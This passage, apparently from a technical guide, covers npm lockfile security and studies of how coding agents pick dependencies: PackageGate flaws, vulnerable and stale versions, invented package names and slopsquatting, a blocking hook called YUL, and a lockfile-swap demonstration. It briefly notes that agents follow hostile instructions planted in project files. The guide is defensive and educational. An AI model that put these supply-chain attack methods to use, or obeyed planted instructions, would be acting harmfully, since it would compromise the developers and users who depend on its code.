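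A frozen install provides almost no evidence that packages are trustworthy. By default, `npm ci` checks the registry for known vulnerabilities and reports any it finds, but it installs the packages anyway. The main security benefit of a frozen install is that it adds no new package or version without a lockfile change, which someone can review.

### PackageGate

In late 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used install scripts to spread through npm packages. The standard advice afterwards was to turn off install scripts and commit a lockfile. Koi, a company that sells package-screening software, looked for ways around both defences and found six flaws, which it named PackageGate. They affected four JavaScript package managers: npm, pnpm, Bun, which also runs JavaScript, and vlt, a newer one from former npm engineers.

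| Package manager | What Koi found | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | No hashes for packages from web addresses; git dependencies could run some scripts despite the block | Fixed in under two weeks |
| vlt | No hashes for packages from web addresses; a package could write files outside its own folder | Fixed in eight days |
| Bun | The list of packages allowed to run scripts matched names without checking sources | Fixed within three weeks |
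| npm | A git dependency could run code with scripts turned off | Closed the report as intended behaviour |

For a package from a web address, pnpm and vlt recorded the address but no hash. The server could therefore return harmless code during review and different code to the build server an hour later, without any change to the lockfile. OSV's *GHSA-7vhp-vf5g-r2fw* (2026), the public advisory for pnpm, adds that archives from git hosts had the same problem, while packages from the npm registry did not. Most packages come from the registry, which limits the damage. But a web address could be in the manifest of a transitive dependency, where `ferry-board`'s developer would be unlikely to notice it.

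Attackers were already using addresses like this. Koi had earlier found PhantomRaven, a campaign that hid malicious code from scanners by keeping it on an outside server. Its packages had more than 86,000 downloads.

The script-blocking flaws arose because each package manager blocked the usual way to run scripts but left another open. pnpm blocked scripts during the build stage but not earlier, when it fetches git dependencies. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69264* (2026) lists versions 10.0.0 to 10.25 as affected, and pnpm fixed both of its flaws in 10.26.0. Bun came with a list of 366 trusted package names, and a package from any web address or repository could run its scripts by using one of those names. Bun fixed this in 1.3.5, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-24910*.

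npm's response was different. Koi reported the flaw on November 26, 2025, and npm closed the report nine days later, replying that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Koi objected that npm's own bug bounty programme listed scripts running despite `--ignore-scripts` as a focus area. Koi has the better argument here. People turn scripts off because they can't vet every package, and the setting is of little use if it works only for packages they already trust.

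GitHub defended the design in SecurityWeek's *‘PackageGate’ Flaws Open JavaScript Ecosystem to Supply Chain Attacks*, saying that anyone who installs a git dependency is trusting the whole repository. It also said it was "actively working to address the new issue".

In February 2026, npm 11.10.0 added an `--allow-git` option that could refuse git dependencies altogether but allowed them all by default. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* justified the option by citing the flaw Koi had reported, in which a git dependency's settings file could make npm run an attacker's program in place of git. npm 12 reversed the default in July 2026, a little over seven months after Koi's report.

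### What npm 12's defaults do to `npm ci`

npm 12 blocks three things unless a project allows them, and the documentation for `npm ci` lists the same defaults as the one for `npm install`. Chainguard's *How to Prepare for and Migrate to npm v12*, a guide from a company that supplies ready-made software images, also applies them to `npm ci`. The two commands differ in how they treat the lockfile, but not in what they block:

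| Blocked by default | What happens during `npm ci` | Where a project can allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Install scripts of dependencies | npm skips the script, prints a warning and continues | `allowScripts` in `package.json` |
| Dependencies from git repositories | The install fails | `allow-git` in `.npmrc`, npm's settings file |
| Archives from other web addresses | The install fails | `allow-remote` in `.npmrc` |

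`npm ci` may not install a package even if it's listed in the lockfile. For example, if `ferry-board` depends on a package from a git repository, `npm ci` won't fetch it, even though the lockfile contains the exact commit. The web-address rule doesn't affect ordinary packages, because archives from the same host as the registry still install. Local folders and archive files are also allowed.

The default for scripts is less strict. If nobody approves `pixelpack`'s script, `npm ci` finishes successfully but never compiles the drawing code, and the failure comes later, when `ferry-board` tries to load it. The `strict-allow-scripts` setting makes the install fail instead. Chainguard recommends it for build servers but not for developers' machines, where installing a new package would fail before the developer had a chance to review its script.

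According to Chainguard, an approval covers only the installed version by default. When an agent later updates `pixelpack`, npm skips the new version's script until somebody approves it. This helps protect against a hijacked release, provided that the agent can't approve the script itself. npm's list of scripts awaiting approval shows the command each one runs. Gooding notes that it doesn't show which files a script touches or whether it uses the network, so reviewers also need to read the script.

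Chainguard's examples use `--allow-git=all`, which allows git dependencies that other packages declare as well as the project's own. npm's narrower value, `root`, allows only those declared in the project's own manifest, so a project with one git dependency of its own should use `root`. npm also accepts `root` for dependencies specified by web address.

The block on install scripts covers dependencies but not `ferry-board`'s own scripts. If a pull request adds a `preinstall` script to the project's manifest, `npm ci` will run it on the build server. npm 12 runs that script before it installs any packages, according to npm's changelog. For automated builds, GitHub recommends using `npm ci --ignore-scripts`, which turns off both dependency and project scripts, and then running the build as a separate command. But this option overrides any approvals, so `pixelpack` would need its own compile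 step.

A pull request can also change `.npmrc`. Adding `dangerously-allow-all-scripts=true` removes the script protection for every package, and two other lines allow git dependencies and outside addresses again. These settings would not appear in the manifest or the lockfile, so a reviewer who reads only the dependency diff would miss them.

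## How coding agents choose and change dependencies

A frozen install reproduces the agent's choice of package even when that choice is bad. When the harbour developer asked for ticket codes that passengers can scan, the agent decided to use a package, chose `qr-sketch`, and picked a version to declare. Researchers have studied such decisions by searching agents' pull requests on GitHub, and by giving agents set tasks and reading the manifests they write.

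### Known-vulnerable versions in agents' pull requests

Singla and colleagues compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. They used text patterns to identify every package that a pull request added, removed or updated in a manifest, across seven package ecosystems. They found 117,062 changes, of which agents made 53,277. They then searched a vulnerability database for each version that a pull request added or moved to, counting only flaws that were already public when the author opened the pull request.

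| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched release existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect | -98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose known-vulnerable versions about 1.5 times as often as humans did, though both rates are low. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix. More than a third required a major-version upgrade, which suggests that agents were picking from older release lines. For example, if `timegrid` 1.4.3 fixes a flaw in 1.4.0, a developer can normally upgrade without changing her own code. If the fix first appears in 2.0.0, she may have to rewrite every line that uses the package.

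Agents compare better on severity. Of the vulnerabilities from humans' choices, 23.3% were critical, compared with 12.0% for agents. The numbers of critical vulnerabilities were close, at 305 for humans and 290 for agents.

The net effect is the number of dependency changes that fixed vulnerabilities minus the number that introduced them. One change can fix or introduce several, so the net effect is not a count of vulnerabilities. Agents made slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones, while humans made three times as many helpful changes as harmful ones.

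### Why the comparison with humans is weak

Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and the humans were doing the same kind of work, and they call the human figures a "contextual baseline". A difference would matter most for the net effect. People usually fix a vulnerable dependency when they set out to update dependencies, and agents seem to get little of that work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) breaks down the same agent pull requests by type. Of 33,549 pull requests, 14,450 added features and 8,106 fixed bugs, but only 896 were labeled routine maintenance, as dependency updates often are. If maintainers kept security updates for themselves and gave agents the features, the net effect would look much like the reported one even if agents and humans were equally careful.

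Humans also added or updated more dependencies per pull request, about six compared with about one for agents. Counting by pull request instead of by dependency reverses the result. Every 100 human pull requests brought in about ten known-vulnerable versions, compared with fewer than three for every 100 agent pull requests. The rate per dependency is the better guide to how well an author picks versions, while the rate per pull request is closer to what a reviewer sees in a day.

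Large pull requests also make the gap of 0.8 percentage points less certain than a sample of tens of thousands of dependencies would suggest. A pull request that sets up a new project can add dozens of packages at once, often from a single template, so those choices aren't independent.

The agent and human pull requests come from similar periods. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates the agent ones from December 2024 to July 2025 and the human ones from January to June 2025. This data is old by the standards of the field. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which describes the dataset the pull requests come from, gives the dataset's cutoff as August 1, 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about two thirds of the total, and only 459 from Claude Code, so the 2.46% mostly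 reflects Codex in the summer of 2025.

In about 800 cases, an agent declared a version with a publicly known flaw when a patched release was available. This is the most reliable finding because it doesn't depend on a comparison with humans. Each case was a mistake unless the project had some reason to stay on the old version.

### How often agents add a package

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined the same collection and found a very different pattern. Only 345 of 26,760 agent pull requests (1.3%) added a new dependency, although 29.5% added a new import statement, the line that makes a package's code available in a file. The agents seem mostly to have imported what the project already had or what came with the language.

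Some of the difference comes from what each study counted. Twist and Zhang's 1.3% is a share of pull requests, while Singla and colleagues' figures are counts of dependencies. Twist and Zhang looked only for new packages, but Singla and colleagues also counted removals and updates. Twist and Zhang covered four languages (C#, Go, Python, and JavaScript/TypeScript) and left out about a fifth of the pull requests. Both studies used data from manifests, so neither counted packages like `pixelpack` that appear only in a lockfile.

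These differences can't explain the whole gap. Singla and colleagues' data contain about 24,000 additions by agents, 45% of the agents' changes, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128. Even allowing for the missing languages, at least one of the two extraction methods is probably faulty.

Twist and Zhang's results by language offer a clue:

| Language | Agent pull requests | Those that add a dependency |
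|---|---|---|
| C# | 1,983 | 120 (6.1%) |
| Python | 7,190 | 200 (2.8%) |
| Go | 10,107 | 16 (0.2%) |
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 9 (0.1%) |

Nine is implausibly few for JavaScript, where small packages are common and 2,847 of the same pull requests imported outside code. A diff shows only the changed lines and a few around them. A line that adds a package to a C# project file is recognizable on its own, but in `package.json`, the line `"qr-sketch": "^1.2.0"` looks like any other setting unless the heading `dependencies` is also visible, and in a long manifest it often isn't. A program that relies on the heading would miss most additions in JavaScript and many in Go, which matches the table. This is only a guess. Twist and Zhang checked 100 diffs per language by hand, which might have caught such misses, but they also list missing context as a limitation.

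Singla and colleagues' count could be too high for a related reason. A diff shows an edited line as one removed and one added, so a reordered or reformatted manifest can look like it adds several new packages. They don't report checking their extraction by hand. The true share of agent pull requests that add a package is probably above 1.3%, but nobody can say by how much until someone reconciles the two datasets.

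Twist and Zhang's other findings depend less on the exact count. Pull requests that added any packages added about six on average, though a few that created whole projects raised that average. The additions leaned towards testing and development tools. Three quarters specified a version or range, with the share varying from 46.9% in C# to 100% in Go and JavaScript. Twist and Zhang call this good practice and contrast it with an earlier finding that chat models mention versions in only about 9% of conversations about libraries. But a specified version can still be vulnerable, and all 924 vulnerable choices in Singla and colleagues' study specified a version.

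### Versions from memory

A language model learns version numbers from its training data, which stops at some date and contains far more text about older releases than recent ones. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which versions models choose when they can't look anything up. They gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for both the code and the version of each package.

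Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks where it gave versions included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Training cutoffs explain little of this, because in 72% to 91% of cases the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended. The versions were typically 9 to 31 months older than that date, and all ten models tended to choose the same few risky releases. One example is version 41.0.3 of the widely used Python package `cryptography`, which has seven known vulnerabilities and installs without warning.

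These percentages are much higher than Singla and colleagues' 2.46%, but they are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues counted tasks with at least one bad version, and a task may use several packages. An agent in a real project can also look up versions, copy them from the existing manifest, or let the package manager choose.

A study from November 2026 shows how much that last option helps. Sharma and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems, based on the most downloaded packages in each. Each task described a feature without mentioning a package. For example, one was to create a new Python project for heavy numerical work, which encourages the agent to use NumPy. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times. Sharma and colleagues called a run stale if the agent declared the target package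 with a version requirement that excluded its latest release. They dropped runs in which the agent never declared that package, usually because it wrote the code itself.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
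| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the total. Actions are ready-made steps for automated builds, such as `actions/checkout`, which copies a project onto the build server. A project names them in a settings file, and no standard command adds them or finds their latest version. Both agents always wrote the version from memory, giving `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the stale share drops to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

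In the other ecosystems, whether the agent got a current version depended mainly on how it declared the package. `npm install`, `uv add`, `cargo add` and `go get` all look up the latest release in the registry and write it into the manifest. Agents that used these commands rarely ended up with an old version. In the stale Cargo runs, the agent had typed in the version itself. Maven has no commonly used equivalent, and the two agents handled it differently. Opus checked Maven's main registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in only 14. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek typed version 5.11.4 of the testing package `junit-jupiter` when 6.1.3 was out.

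Looking up package versions doesn't always help. DeepSeek twice consulted a search service whose index was out of date. In another run it found the latest release of a database package, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability", apparently put off by a new numbering scheme. But some old versions were sensible choices. Both agents used an old release of a Go package because newer ones required a newer version of Go than the machine had, and both used old Kotlin releases in a project that had to run on Java 7.

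The clean result for npm is encouraging for `ferry-board`, but it comes from only 17 runs, because the agents never declared the target package in most of the npm tasks. The study also measured the age of releases, not their safety, and an old release may have no known flaws while the newest may be malicious.

The study also checked the versions declared in manifests, not the versions installed. If an agent writes `>=1.4.0` for `timegrid` while the lockfile still has 1.4.0, the study would count the run as up to date because the declaration allows the latest release. A frozen install would still fetch the old version. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may understate how often projects end up with outdated packages.

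### Blocking outdated versions as the agent writes them

Sharma and colleagues also built YUL, a tool that refuses stale declarations. It runs as a hook, a fixed check that the harness performs before an action. If a hook blocks the action, it can send the model a message explaining why.

If the agent tries to write a Python manifest with `numpy==1.26.4`, `pandas<3` and `numpyfast`, YUL reads the text before it reaches the disk and looks up each name in the registry. NumPy's latest release is 2.5.4, the latest pandas is 3.0.6, and `numpyfast` doesn't exist. YUL blocks the write and returns instructions to use NumPy 2.5.4, change the pandas range to `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`, and replace `numpyfast` with a real package. When the model tries again, YUL checks the new version the same way. YUL also checks commands, so it would stop `npm install` with an old version number but allow `npm install qr-sketch`,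 which names no version.

Sharma and colleagues then reran all the tasks with YUL installed. Opus tried to declare a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek tried to in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%). Many of these cases again involved GitHub Actions. Without them, the figures are 10 of 13 for Opus, which is a very small sample, and 25 of 25 for DeepSeek.

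Two of Opus's three failures came from a part of the Cargo manifest that YUL didn't read, and the third from a deliberate choice of an older version for compatibility. DeepSeek's two failures occurred when YUL recommended releases newer than anything in the model's training data, and DeepSeek mistook the message for a prompt injection (text that an attacker has planted to manipulate a model). In one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". Similar suspicions appeared in 11 of its runs altogether, but it usually accepted the recommendation after checking. Opus never objected, probably because Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, while OpenCode passes them on as an unexplained error.

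DeepSeek's suspicion was misplaced here, but it is generally reasonable because agents do follow hostile setup instructions that attackers leave in project files. YUL kept the stale declaration out of the manifest in those two runs but couldn't make the model write the right one, which shows that blocking an action doesn't necessarily persuade the model to take the correct one.

A simpler alternative is to tell the agent to use recent, safe versions. Wang and colleagues tried such instructions on models without tools and found no meaningful improvement, whereas giving the models suitable versions from an outside source cut vulnerabilities substantially. An agent may do better because it can run a command to follow the instruction, but it can also ignore the instruction, which it can't do with a hook.

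### Invented package names

Researchers call a package name invented by a model, such as `numpyfast`, a package hallucination. It is harmless until somebody registers it. Anyone can publish a package under an unused name on npm or PyPI, so an attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, collect the package names that don't exist, and upload malware under the most frequent ones. This attack is called slopsquatting. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the word came from an April 2025 conversation about using registries' logs of failed requests to find which invented names developers were trying to install.

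*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. It covered 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code generated by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. Those models are long out of date, but people still cite the study's figures when discussing coding agents.

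*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual test, whether a name appears in the registry, wrongly counts modules that come with the language as hallucinations. For example, Python's `math` is not on PyPI because every copy of Python already includes it. In the paper's tests, this mistake raised the apparent hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

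Even with the correction, the eight small open models that Djire and colleagues tested invented between 16% and 48% of the packages they named. These models have 1 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, and are much weaker than the ones behind leading agents. Giving the models a list of relevant packages from the registry lowered the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. In JavaScript, however, the list raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and Djire and colleagues suspect a fault in how they searched npm's packages. Prompts that already contained an invented name raised the rate by up to 45 percentage points. An agent that reads a made-up name in a bug report or an old tutorial may be affected in the same way.

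The best evidence on stronger models comes from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which repeated Spracklen and colleagues' experiment on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the revised results of November 2026, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages the models named didn't exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. The revision lowered the earlier figures by about a fifth, mainly because it stopped counting correct import statements as invented package names. For example, Python code imports the package PyYAML as `yaml`.

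All five models invented 104 of the same package names. More than half of these differed from a real package's name by one character. A shared name is more useful to an attacker because one malicious upload could reach users of several companies' models.

So far, few people seem to have registered the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 such names, 25 belonged to real packages about six months later. At least one of those packages carried malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

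None of these three studies tested agents, which have an advantage over models that only write code. If an agent runs `npm install` with an unregistered name, npm returns an error and the agent has to try something else. But if an attacker has published a package under that name, the install succeeds. Spracklen and colleagues warned that checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is safe. YUL's check has the same limit. It currently blocks `numpyfast`, but it would accept the latest release of a malicious `numpyfast` if someone published one.

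### What passing tests do not show

An agent typically works until the tests pass, and most benchmarks for coding agents score it the same way. Singla and colleagues argue that this hides bad dependency decisions, because a program can work perfectly with the wrong package. Some mistakes do come to light when the agent installs the package or runs the tests, and others don't:

| Mistake | Does the install or a test reveal it? |
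|---|---|
| The name or version doesn't exist | Yes, the install fails |
| The version doesn't suit the code or the machine | Often |
| The version has a known vulnerability | Rarely, since tests seldom try to exploit a flaw |
| The project didn't need the package | No |
| An attacker has registered an invented name | No, if the package also does what the code expects |
| The agent left an old vulnerable package in place | No, and the dependency diff doesn't show it either |

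The mistakes near the top can be very common without doing much harm. In Wang and colleagues' study, between 37% and 80% of the programs failed a compatibility check when the model wrote versions beside the import statements, mainly because the packages wouldn't install. An agent would notice a failed install and try again, but it would have no reason to retry after installing `cryptography` 41.0.3.

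Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, to measure the hidden mistakes. It would give an agent a fixed copy of a project and a task, run the tests, and also score what the agent did to the manifest. There are four kinds of task: the project already has a suitable package that the agent should use, a new package is justified, a new package is possible but unnecessary, or the agent has to change a version without choosing a vulnerable or forbidden one. In one example, the agent has to repair date parsing in a project that already includes `dateutil`, a Python package for dates. The agent fails if it adds a second date package or writes its own parser, even if every test passes.

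DepDec-Bench is so far only a design for a benchmark, with no published results for any agent. Each task would come in two forms, one where the prompt states the rules, such as "no new dependencies", and one where the agent has to use its own judgement. An agent that does well only when the prompt states the rules needs a project that writes them down. Scoring will be hard because reasonable developers disagree about when a package is worth adding, and Singla and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no single right answer.

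### Small error rates and many pull requests

Li and colleagues collected 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories and estimated that agents were already opening thousands a day. At the rates in Singla and colleagues' data, a team that receives 200 agent pull requests a month would get about 220 added or updated dependencies, five or six of them at versions with a known vulnerability. A reviewer would have to find those five or six among manifest changes that are mostly fine, in pull requests whose tests pass.

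Reviewers seem to treat some agent pull requests that change dependencies with more caution. Twist and Zhang found that projects merged 57.4% of agent pull requests that added a dependency, against 72.5% of all agent pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues found lower merge rates and longer reviews for agents' security-related changes, which include security updates to dependencies. But rejection was more strongly associated with long and complicated pull requests than with security topics. A one-line change to a version number is short and simple, so it may get less attention than it deserves.

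Human attention is also becoming a smaller part of review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. This may improve checks for known vulnerabilities, since a program can look up 220 versions in seconds. It is harder to automate judging whether `ferry-board` needed `qr-sketch` at all, and a reviewing model may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the change. The ten models in Wang and colleagues' study preferred the same risky versions, and the five in Churilov's invented many of the same package names, so a second model's approval is weaker evidence than a second person's would be.

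## Reviewing the manifest and lockfile diff in a pull request

The pull request for ticket codes passes its tests, and `npm ci` succeeds, but a reviewer still has to decide whether `ferry-board` should depend on the packages in it. The reviewer needs to know which packages changed and why, but doesn't need to read all of a long lockfile.

### A review procedure

A reviewer can ask four questions, in this order:

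1. Did the task need the new package? The project or the language may already have something that does the job.
2. Are the name and source right? The name should be exactly the one the developer would have chosen by hand, and every address in the lockfile should belong to a registry that the project uses.
3. Does each lockfile change follow from the manifest change? A new entry should be something that the requested package depends on, directly or through another package. An upgraded entry should have a reason to move.
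4. Did any hash change while the version stayed the same?

If the answer to the first question is no, the new packages are removed and nobody has to check them. The reviewer should still ask the last two questions about the rest of the lockfile, because those changes may be unrelated to the requested package. The manifest's other settings and `.npmrc` are also worth checking, because a pull request can use them to approve install scripts or allow packages from outside addresses.

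### A worked example

Take a longer version of the `qr-sketch` pull request, in which `pixelpack` has two dependencies of its own, `bytegrid` and `inkwell`. The manifest gains one line, `"qr-sketch": "^1.2.0"`. The lockfile gets a copy of that line and changes in six other places. This excerpt shortens the addresses and hashes, and omits them for the four new packages, which all come from npm's registry:

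```diff
+  "node_modules/bytegrid": {
+    "version": "2.0.1"
+  },
+  "node_modules/inkwell": {
+    "version": "1.1.4"
+  },
+  "node_modules/pixelpack": {
+    "version": "0.9.3",
+    "hasInstallScript": true,
+    "dependencies": {
+      "bytegrid": "^2.0.0",
+      "inkwell": "^1.1.0"
+    }
+  },
+  "node_modules/qr-sketch": {
+    "version": "1.2.0",
+    "dependencies": {
+      "pixelpack": "^0.9.0"
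+    }
+  },
   "node_modules/timegrid": {
-    "version": "1.4.0",
-    "resolved": "registry.npmjs.org/.../timegrid-1.4.0.tgz",
-    "integrity": "sha512-k3Vw9T...",
+    "version": "1.6.2",
+    "resolved": "registry.npmjs.org/.../timegrid-1.6.2.tgz",
+    "integrity": "sha512-Qd81xM...",
   },
   "node_modules/zonetable": {
     "version": "3.1.0",
-    "resolved": "registry.npmjs.org/.../zonetable-3.1.0.tgz",
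-    "integrity": "sha512-7bLr0e..."
+    "resolved": "npmjs-files.example/.../zonetable-3.1.0.tgz",
+    "integrity": "sha512-pX2c5N..."
   }
```

**Need.** Drawing a scannable code without a package means implementing its error correction, so using a package is reasonable. This one brings in three others, and `pixelpack` would compile code during installation. A departures page draws a few small images and hardly needs fast compiled drawing code, so the reviewer could ask the agent to look for a simpler package. A Go developer interviewed by Gamage and colleagues made a similar request when a collaborator wanted to import a whole package for one file. The developer suggested copying the file instead.

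**Name and source.** The reviewer looks up `qr-sketch` in the registry to check that it is the intended package, not a look-alike. Finding it there isn't enough, since an attacker may have registered the name. The four new packages come from the usual registry, but `zonetable` now comes from `npmjs-files.example`, which `ferry-board` has never used.

**Lockfile changes.** `qr-sketch` depends on `pixelpack`, which depends on `bytegrid` and `inkwell`, so the manifest change explains all four additions. In a longer lockfile, `npm ls inkwell --package-lock-only` prints this chain without installing anything. The manifest change doesn't explain the `timegrid` upgrade, because the range is still `^1.4.0`, version 1.4.0 still fits, and none of the new packages uses `timegrid`. Version 1.6.2 may be fine, but the pull request would ship a year of changes to time-zone arithmetic when its title mentions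 only ticket codes. The reviewer should ask for the old entry to be restored and the upgrade to be moved to a separate pull request.

**Hashes.** `zonetable` is still at 3.1.0, but its hash is different, so the new address served different bytes under the old version number. The command `npm view zonetable@3.1.0 dist.integrity` prints the registry's hash for that version. If it matches the old lockfile entry, the registry's copy hasn't changed and the pull request has substituted another archive. That substitution is enough to block the merge, and nobody should install the new archive to see what it does.

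### Innocent explanations

Most odd-looking lockfile changes are harmless, and a reviewer who treats each one as an attack will soon stop looking. The following table gives the common explanations and ways to test them:

| What the diff shows | What it can innocently mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New host, same SHA-512 hash | Somebody's machine uses a company mirror or Yarn's address for npm's registry | The project trusts the new host; the hash shows that the archive is the same |
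| `http` became `https` on many lines | Somebody followed old security advice | Nothing else on those lines changed |
| Same version, SHA-1 hash replaced by SHA-512, or the reverse | A tool rewrote the hashes in another format | The new hash matches the registry's |
| Same version, different SHA-512 hash | A code-hosting site packed the same files differently | The package really comes from such a site |
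| Unrelated upgrade | Somebody ran a general update, or a new package needs a newer shared dependency | Another changed package requires the new version |

*Recommended security update* (Nison, 2019) explains why many addresses in a lockfile can change at once. Yarn's registry is another name for npm's, so moving between the two can rewrite every address. For a few months in 2018, npm's registry returned addresses beginning with `http`, which doesn't encrypt the download. Nison advised users to replace these throughout their lockfiles with a single command, which would have produced a very long but harmless diff.

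Hashes in npm lockfiles have switched formats often enough that someone wrote a tool to repair them. *Fix Lockfile Integrity* (yoavain) describes a program that converts SHA-1 hashes back to SHA-512. This repair changes the hash but not the version, so it triggers the fourth question. A change from SHA-512 to SHA-1 is worth correcting even when it is accidental.

None of these explanations fits `zonetable`. A mirror would have served the same bytes, both hashes are SHA-512, and npm's public registry doesn't let publishers replace the contents of a version.

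### Liran Tal's 2019 demonstration

In September 2019, the developer Liran Tal showed how easily a change like the one to `zonetable` could get past a reviewer. Snyk's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules* (2019) describes his pull request to an open-source JavaScript project that used `ms`, a small package that converts times to and from milliseconds. The project's lockfile listed several versions of `ms`. Tal kept the version numbers the same and changed only the address of version 2.1.1 to point to a copy in his own GitHub repository.

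He then went through the checklist that a careful maintainer might use. The packages he had added were well known and had no reported vulnerabilities, their names were spelled correctly, and the versions were real. The pull request passed because the malicious part was in an address that the checklist didn't cover. Yarn, the package manager in his example, takes the address from the lockfile, so anyone installing the project after a merge would have received his copy.

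Tal's version of `ms` had an install script that printed a message and wrote "hello" to a file. A real attacker could have stolen credentials during installation, or changed how the package behaved when the program ran. The GitHub address was fairly easy to notice for anyone who reached that line of the diff, but Tal pointed out that an attacker could buy a domain that differed from the npm registry's by one letter.

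Tal demonstrated that the attack works technically and that the diff looks ordinary, but he did not try the change on a sample of projects, so his demonstration doesn't measure how many maintainers would have merged it.

Tal recommended reviewing lockfile changes carefully, accepting them only from core maintainers, and leaving lockfiles out of libraries. Accepting changes only from core maintainers gives less protection now that an agent may have written a maintainer's pull request. He also wrote lockfile-lint, a program that checks the addresses automatically.

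Some package managers have since added defences. Yarn's *Security* describes a "hardened mode" that compares the lockfile with the registry's information during installation. Current versions of Yarn turn it on by default for pull requests in public GitHub repositories. It makes installs significantly slower, so Yarn suggests running it in only one of a project's automated jobs. npm 12 blocks archives from outside addresses by default, which should also stop an install from Tal's repository unless the project allows such addresses.

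### Why lockfile diffs go unread

Tal's pull request changed about 500 lines of the lockfile, which he called low, and he had seen lockfile diffs with thousands. A JavaScript developer whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed said that Git had trouble displaying such long diffs. A Python developer was much more likely to review the manifest than the lockfile. By contrast, a Go developer said that his `go.mod` files usually fit on one screen and were easy to review.

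Code-hosting sites also hide lockfiles. GitHub classifies files with a program called Linguist and suppresses generated ones in diffs, according to Linguist's documentation, RubyDoc.info's *Class*. Linguist counts the lockfiles of npm, pnpm, Cargo, Poetry, Pipenv, uv and Bun as generated, so a reviewer sees the filename and has to click to load the contents.

People disagree about whether lockfiles belong in this category. The lockfile for Deno, a JavaScript runtime, is now on the list, but `yarn.lock` isn't. According to *Syntax highlighting for deno.lock*, a discussion between a Linguist contributor and Deno users, `yarn.lock` lost its generated label at some point, and the choice seems to depend on each package manager's community. Some communities think that people should review lockfiles.

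A project can override the default with one line in a `.gitattributes` file. GitHub documents the `linguist-generated` setting mainly as a way to hide more files, but setting it to `false` shows a file that would otherwise be hidden. Rust's *gitattributes* does this for the `Cargo.lock` of one part of the Rust compiler. For `ferry-board`, the line would be `package-lock.json linguist-generated=false`, which would make the diff visible but not shorten it.

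Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, lets each project choose which files to hide. The example in Atlassian's *Exclude files from pull request diffs* hides `package-lock.json`. The file is still listed as changed, but the diff does not show its contents.

### How regeneration turns one change into many

The most avoidable cause of a long diff is deleting the lockfile and generating a new one. TkDodo's *Solving conflicts in package-lock.json* describes how this usually happens. Two branches each add a package, and whichever merges second has a conflict in the lockfile. The conflict can cover hundreds of lines that nobody wrote, so people are tempted to delete the file and run `npm install`.

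The table shows what this would do to `ferry-board`, whose lockfile is a year old. In the last column, somebody has deleted both the lockfile and `node_modules` before adding `qr-sketch`:

| Package | Old lockfile | After `npm install qr-sketch` | After deleting and reinstalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `timegrid` | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 | **1.6.2** |
| `signpost` | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 | **2.3.0** |
| `zonetable` | 3.1.0 | 3.1.0 | **3.5.0** |
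| `leapfile` | not installed | not installed | **1.0.0** |
| `qr-sketch` | not installed | **1.2.0** | **1.2.0** |
| `pixelpack` | not installed | **0.9.3** | **0.9.3** |
| `bytegrid` | not installed | **2.0.1** | **2.0.1** |
| `inkwell` | not installed | **1.1.4** | **1.1.4** |

The ordinary install adds four packages and doesn't change the existing ones. Deleting the lockfile before installing changes every package in the project and adds `leapfile`, which is unrelated to ticket codes. The manifest diff is the same single line in both cases.

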